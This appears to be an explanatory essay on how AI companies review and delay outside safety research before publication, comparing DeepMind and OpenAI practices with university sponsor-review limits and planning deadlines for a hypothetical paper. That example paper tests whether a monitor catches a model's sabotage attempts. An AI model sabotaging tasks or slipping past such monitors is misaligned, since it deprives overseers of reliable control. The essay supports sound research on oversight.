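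DeepMind may have lost some researchers because of its stricter publication rules. In 2023, it hired about 12 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Zeki Data, which compiled these figures, thinks the rules may have contributed. But Nolan also reports poaching by rivals, low morale and the appeal of stock in companies about to go public, so it is hard to tell how much the rules mattered.

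OpenAI's review allegedly focused more on the company's image than on protecting secrets. A former employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about optics rather than the quality of the work. People became reluctant to start projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides.

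Tom Cunningham, an economist, made a complaint similar to that of Transformer's unnamed sources. He left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on publishing. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarizes a Wired investigation. Four people told Wired that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

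The team's position within the company gives some reason for concern. Its leader reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may well be right, but a public affairs department would be happy to release it.

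In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders criticizes what the article describes as Lehane's rule against releasing problems without solutions. If OpenAI applied such a rule to safety papers, it would block many useful ones. For example, the monitoring team might show convincingly that a monitor misses half of a model's sabotage attempts but not know how to improve the monitor.

Company review sometimes does little damage. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5, and Lucas Sato of METR listed on LessWrong what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered the review reasonable for a report that wasn't meant to serve as formal oversight. METR depends on OpenAI for access, but his account is more specific than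 most of the complaints, and other testers could publish similar lists.

### Why it is hard to count suppressed papers

A list of publications can't show how many papers a company refused to release. DeepMind describes the 269 items on its page as a selection, so a paper missing from the list may have appeared elsewhere. The accounts from OpenAI suggest that many of the lost projects never became drafts, so counting rejected papers would miss them.

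Anthropic's fellows have a publication rate of over 65%, but this doesn't show whether the company refused any of their papers, because unfinished projects and failed experiments also lower the rate. People who know of a refusal may not disclose it because they have signed confidentiality agreements or hope to work for the company again.

Saunders compares OpenAI's unpublished research to the failed clinical trials that drug companies kept to themselves for decades. Medicine now has public registries where researchers record a trial before they know its result, so outsiders can notice if the result never appears. AI companies have no equivalent for their safety research. They could at least report each year how many papers they reviewed, how many they delayed or refused, and why. This wouldn't reveal projects that people abandoned before review, but it would show whether the stories from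 former staff are typical.

### What universities accept

Universities have dealt with sponsors who want to see papers first for a long time. They generally allow a short delay but no veto.

Harvard University gives sponsors up to 30 days to review a paper or talk, with another 30 when necessary, after which the authors can go ahead. Sponsors can use the time to look for patentable material, uses of their name, and confidential information included by mistake. Under the University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research*, a sponsor has 60 days to comment and check for proprietary data, or up to 90 days in total if it also screens for intellectual property. The university won't let sponsors veto or censor research.

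Stanford University's *Openness in Research* also sets a 90-day limit, and Stanford won't agree to any delay if it has reason to expect at the start that the sponsor will try to suppress the results. Stanford's *Openness in Research Checklist* includes a question about whether a sponsor wants to review papers for anything besides patents and proprietary information. OpenAI's review for "appropriate context" would presumably be a concern under that question.

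The published OpenAI testing contract restricts publication more than some universities can accept. The University of Utah's *Policies & Compliance* requires that researchers be free to publish without a sponsor's prior approval, whereas OpenAI's testers need written approval. A professor can't simply agree to an exception. Arizona State University, which allows sponsors 30 days for review, warns that wider restrictions may remove its exemption for fundamental research under US export control laws and lead to substantial penalties.

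These protections don't cover every joint project, because they mainly govern agreements that the university makes. If a company funds the professor's lab, the university's contracts office will examine the terms, but a student who takes leave for a company fellowship may sign a personal agreement that the office never sees. Stanford University's *Rights and Responsibilities in the Conduct of Research* gives faculty the right to share their findings without sponsors suppressing or changing them, but that doesn't release a co-author at DeepMind from an employment contract. DeepMind's reported embargo of six months is about twice the longest delay at any of these universities.

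### A four-week review in September

Suppose the company wants four weeks to review the monitoring paper. To meet ICLR's September 25 deadline, the team has to finish its draft by August 28, about a week after the fellow's 12-week program ends. If writing takes three weeks, the experiments have to stop on August 7, two weeks earlier than in the plan without company review.

The draft is due even earlier if the company takes as long as a university would allow:

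| Length of review | Draft due for a NeurIPS workshop (August 29) | Draft due for ICLR (September 25) | Draft due for ICML (January 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | August 1 | August 28 | December 25 |
| 30 days | July 30 | August 26 | December 23 |
| 60 days | June 30 | July 27 | November 23 |
| 90 days | May 31 | June 27 | October 24 |

With a 90-day review, a team would have to finish its workshop paper the day before the project starts. Universities consider 90 days a short delay, and for a journal article it often is, but it is longer than most mentorship programs, so a team can comply with its university's policy and still have no chance of meeting the conference deadline.

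ICLR closes the author list on September 18, so if the company has to decide by then whether its researcher can be named, its four-week review has to start by August 21. The mentor's forum post also needs clearance. To publish it on September 4, the team would have to send the company a draft by August 7, when the experiments have only just finished. The mentor should probably postpone the post and have the company review it with the paper.

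A six-month embargo would do much more harm. If it began on August 28, it would end in late February 2027, after ICML's deadline. The next of the three big conferences would be NeurIPS, whose deadline will probably be in May, the month the student graduates.

The team will need the company's permission again in November, when it answers ICLR's reviewers in a public discussion. Authors have 13 days to respond, so if a reviewer asks for another test on the company's model, a second four-week company review would finish after the discussion had closed. The company should agree in advance to check new results within two or three days, or to let its researcher approve any that contain no new kind of confidential information.

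### Terms to agree on in June

The company researcher should tell the company's reviewers about the project before the experiments start. A one-page outline could include two possible headline results, one in which the monitor catches most sabotage and one in which it misses half. If the company would approve only the first, the team learns this in June and can choose another model or question. The company can't promise to approve an unwritten paper, but it will find it harder to object to a bad result in September if it accepted that possibility at the start.

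The team should also ask for a fixed review period, after which it may publish even if the company hasn't replied, as Harvard's rules provide. Company lawyers may dislike this because one missed email could release a secret. Naming two people to receive the draft and sending a reminder a week before the period ends would make that less likely.

The most valuable limit is on what the company can cut. The agreement could let it remove confidential technical details, personal data and unfixed security flaws, while leaving conclusions to the authors. Staff can still suggest corrections, which the authors should welcome because employees may know that a test used the wrong settings. METR's 2026 arrangement is a useful precedent because four large companies accepted it. METR also told readers whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions, and a conference paper could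 include a similar sentence. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Shared terms would save each team from negotiating its own.

A fellow has little power to demand any of this. The professor has more, because the university's contracts office can refuse an agreement that breaks its rules, and the company then has to change the terms or lose the collaboration.

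The team can also repeat its main experiment on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This suits the monitoring project particularly well because the monitor has to read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave only some of its outside testers direct access to that reasoning. With an open-weight model, the team can read all of it, and other researchers can repeat the test. But an open-weight model may behave differently from the company's, so the result can't show whether the company's own monitor works.

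A paper on an open-weight model still has to go through company review if the company researcher is an author. The team can't leave out an author who contributed significantly, so to avoid review it has to divide the work at the beginning. The student, the fellow and the mentor could write the paper on open-weight models, while the company researcher leads a separate study of the company's model with whoever is willing to wait for approval.
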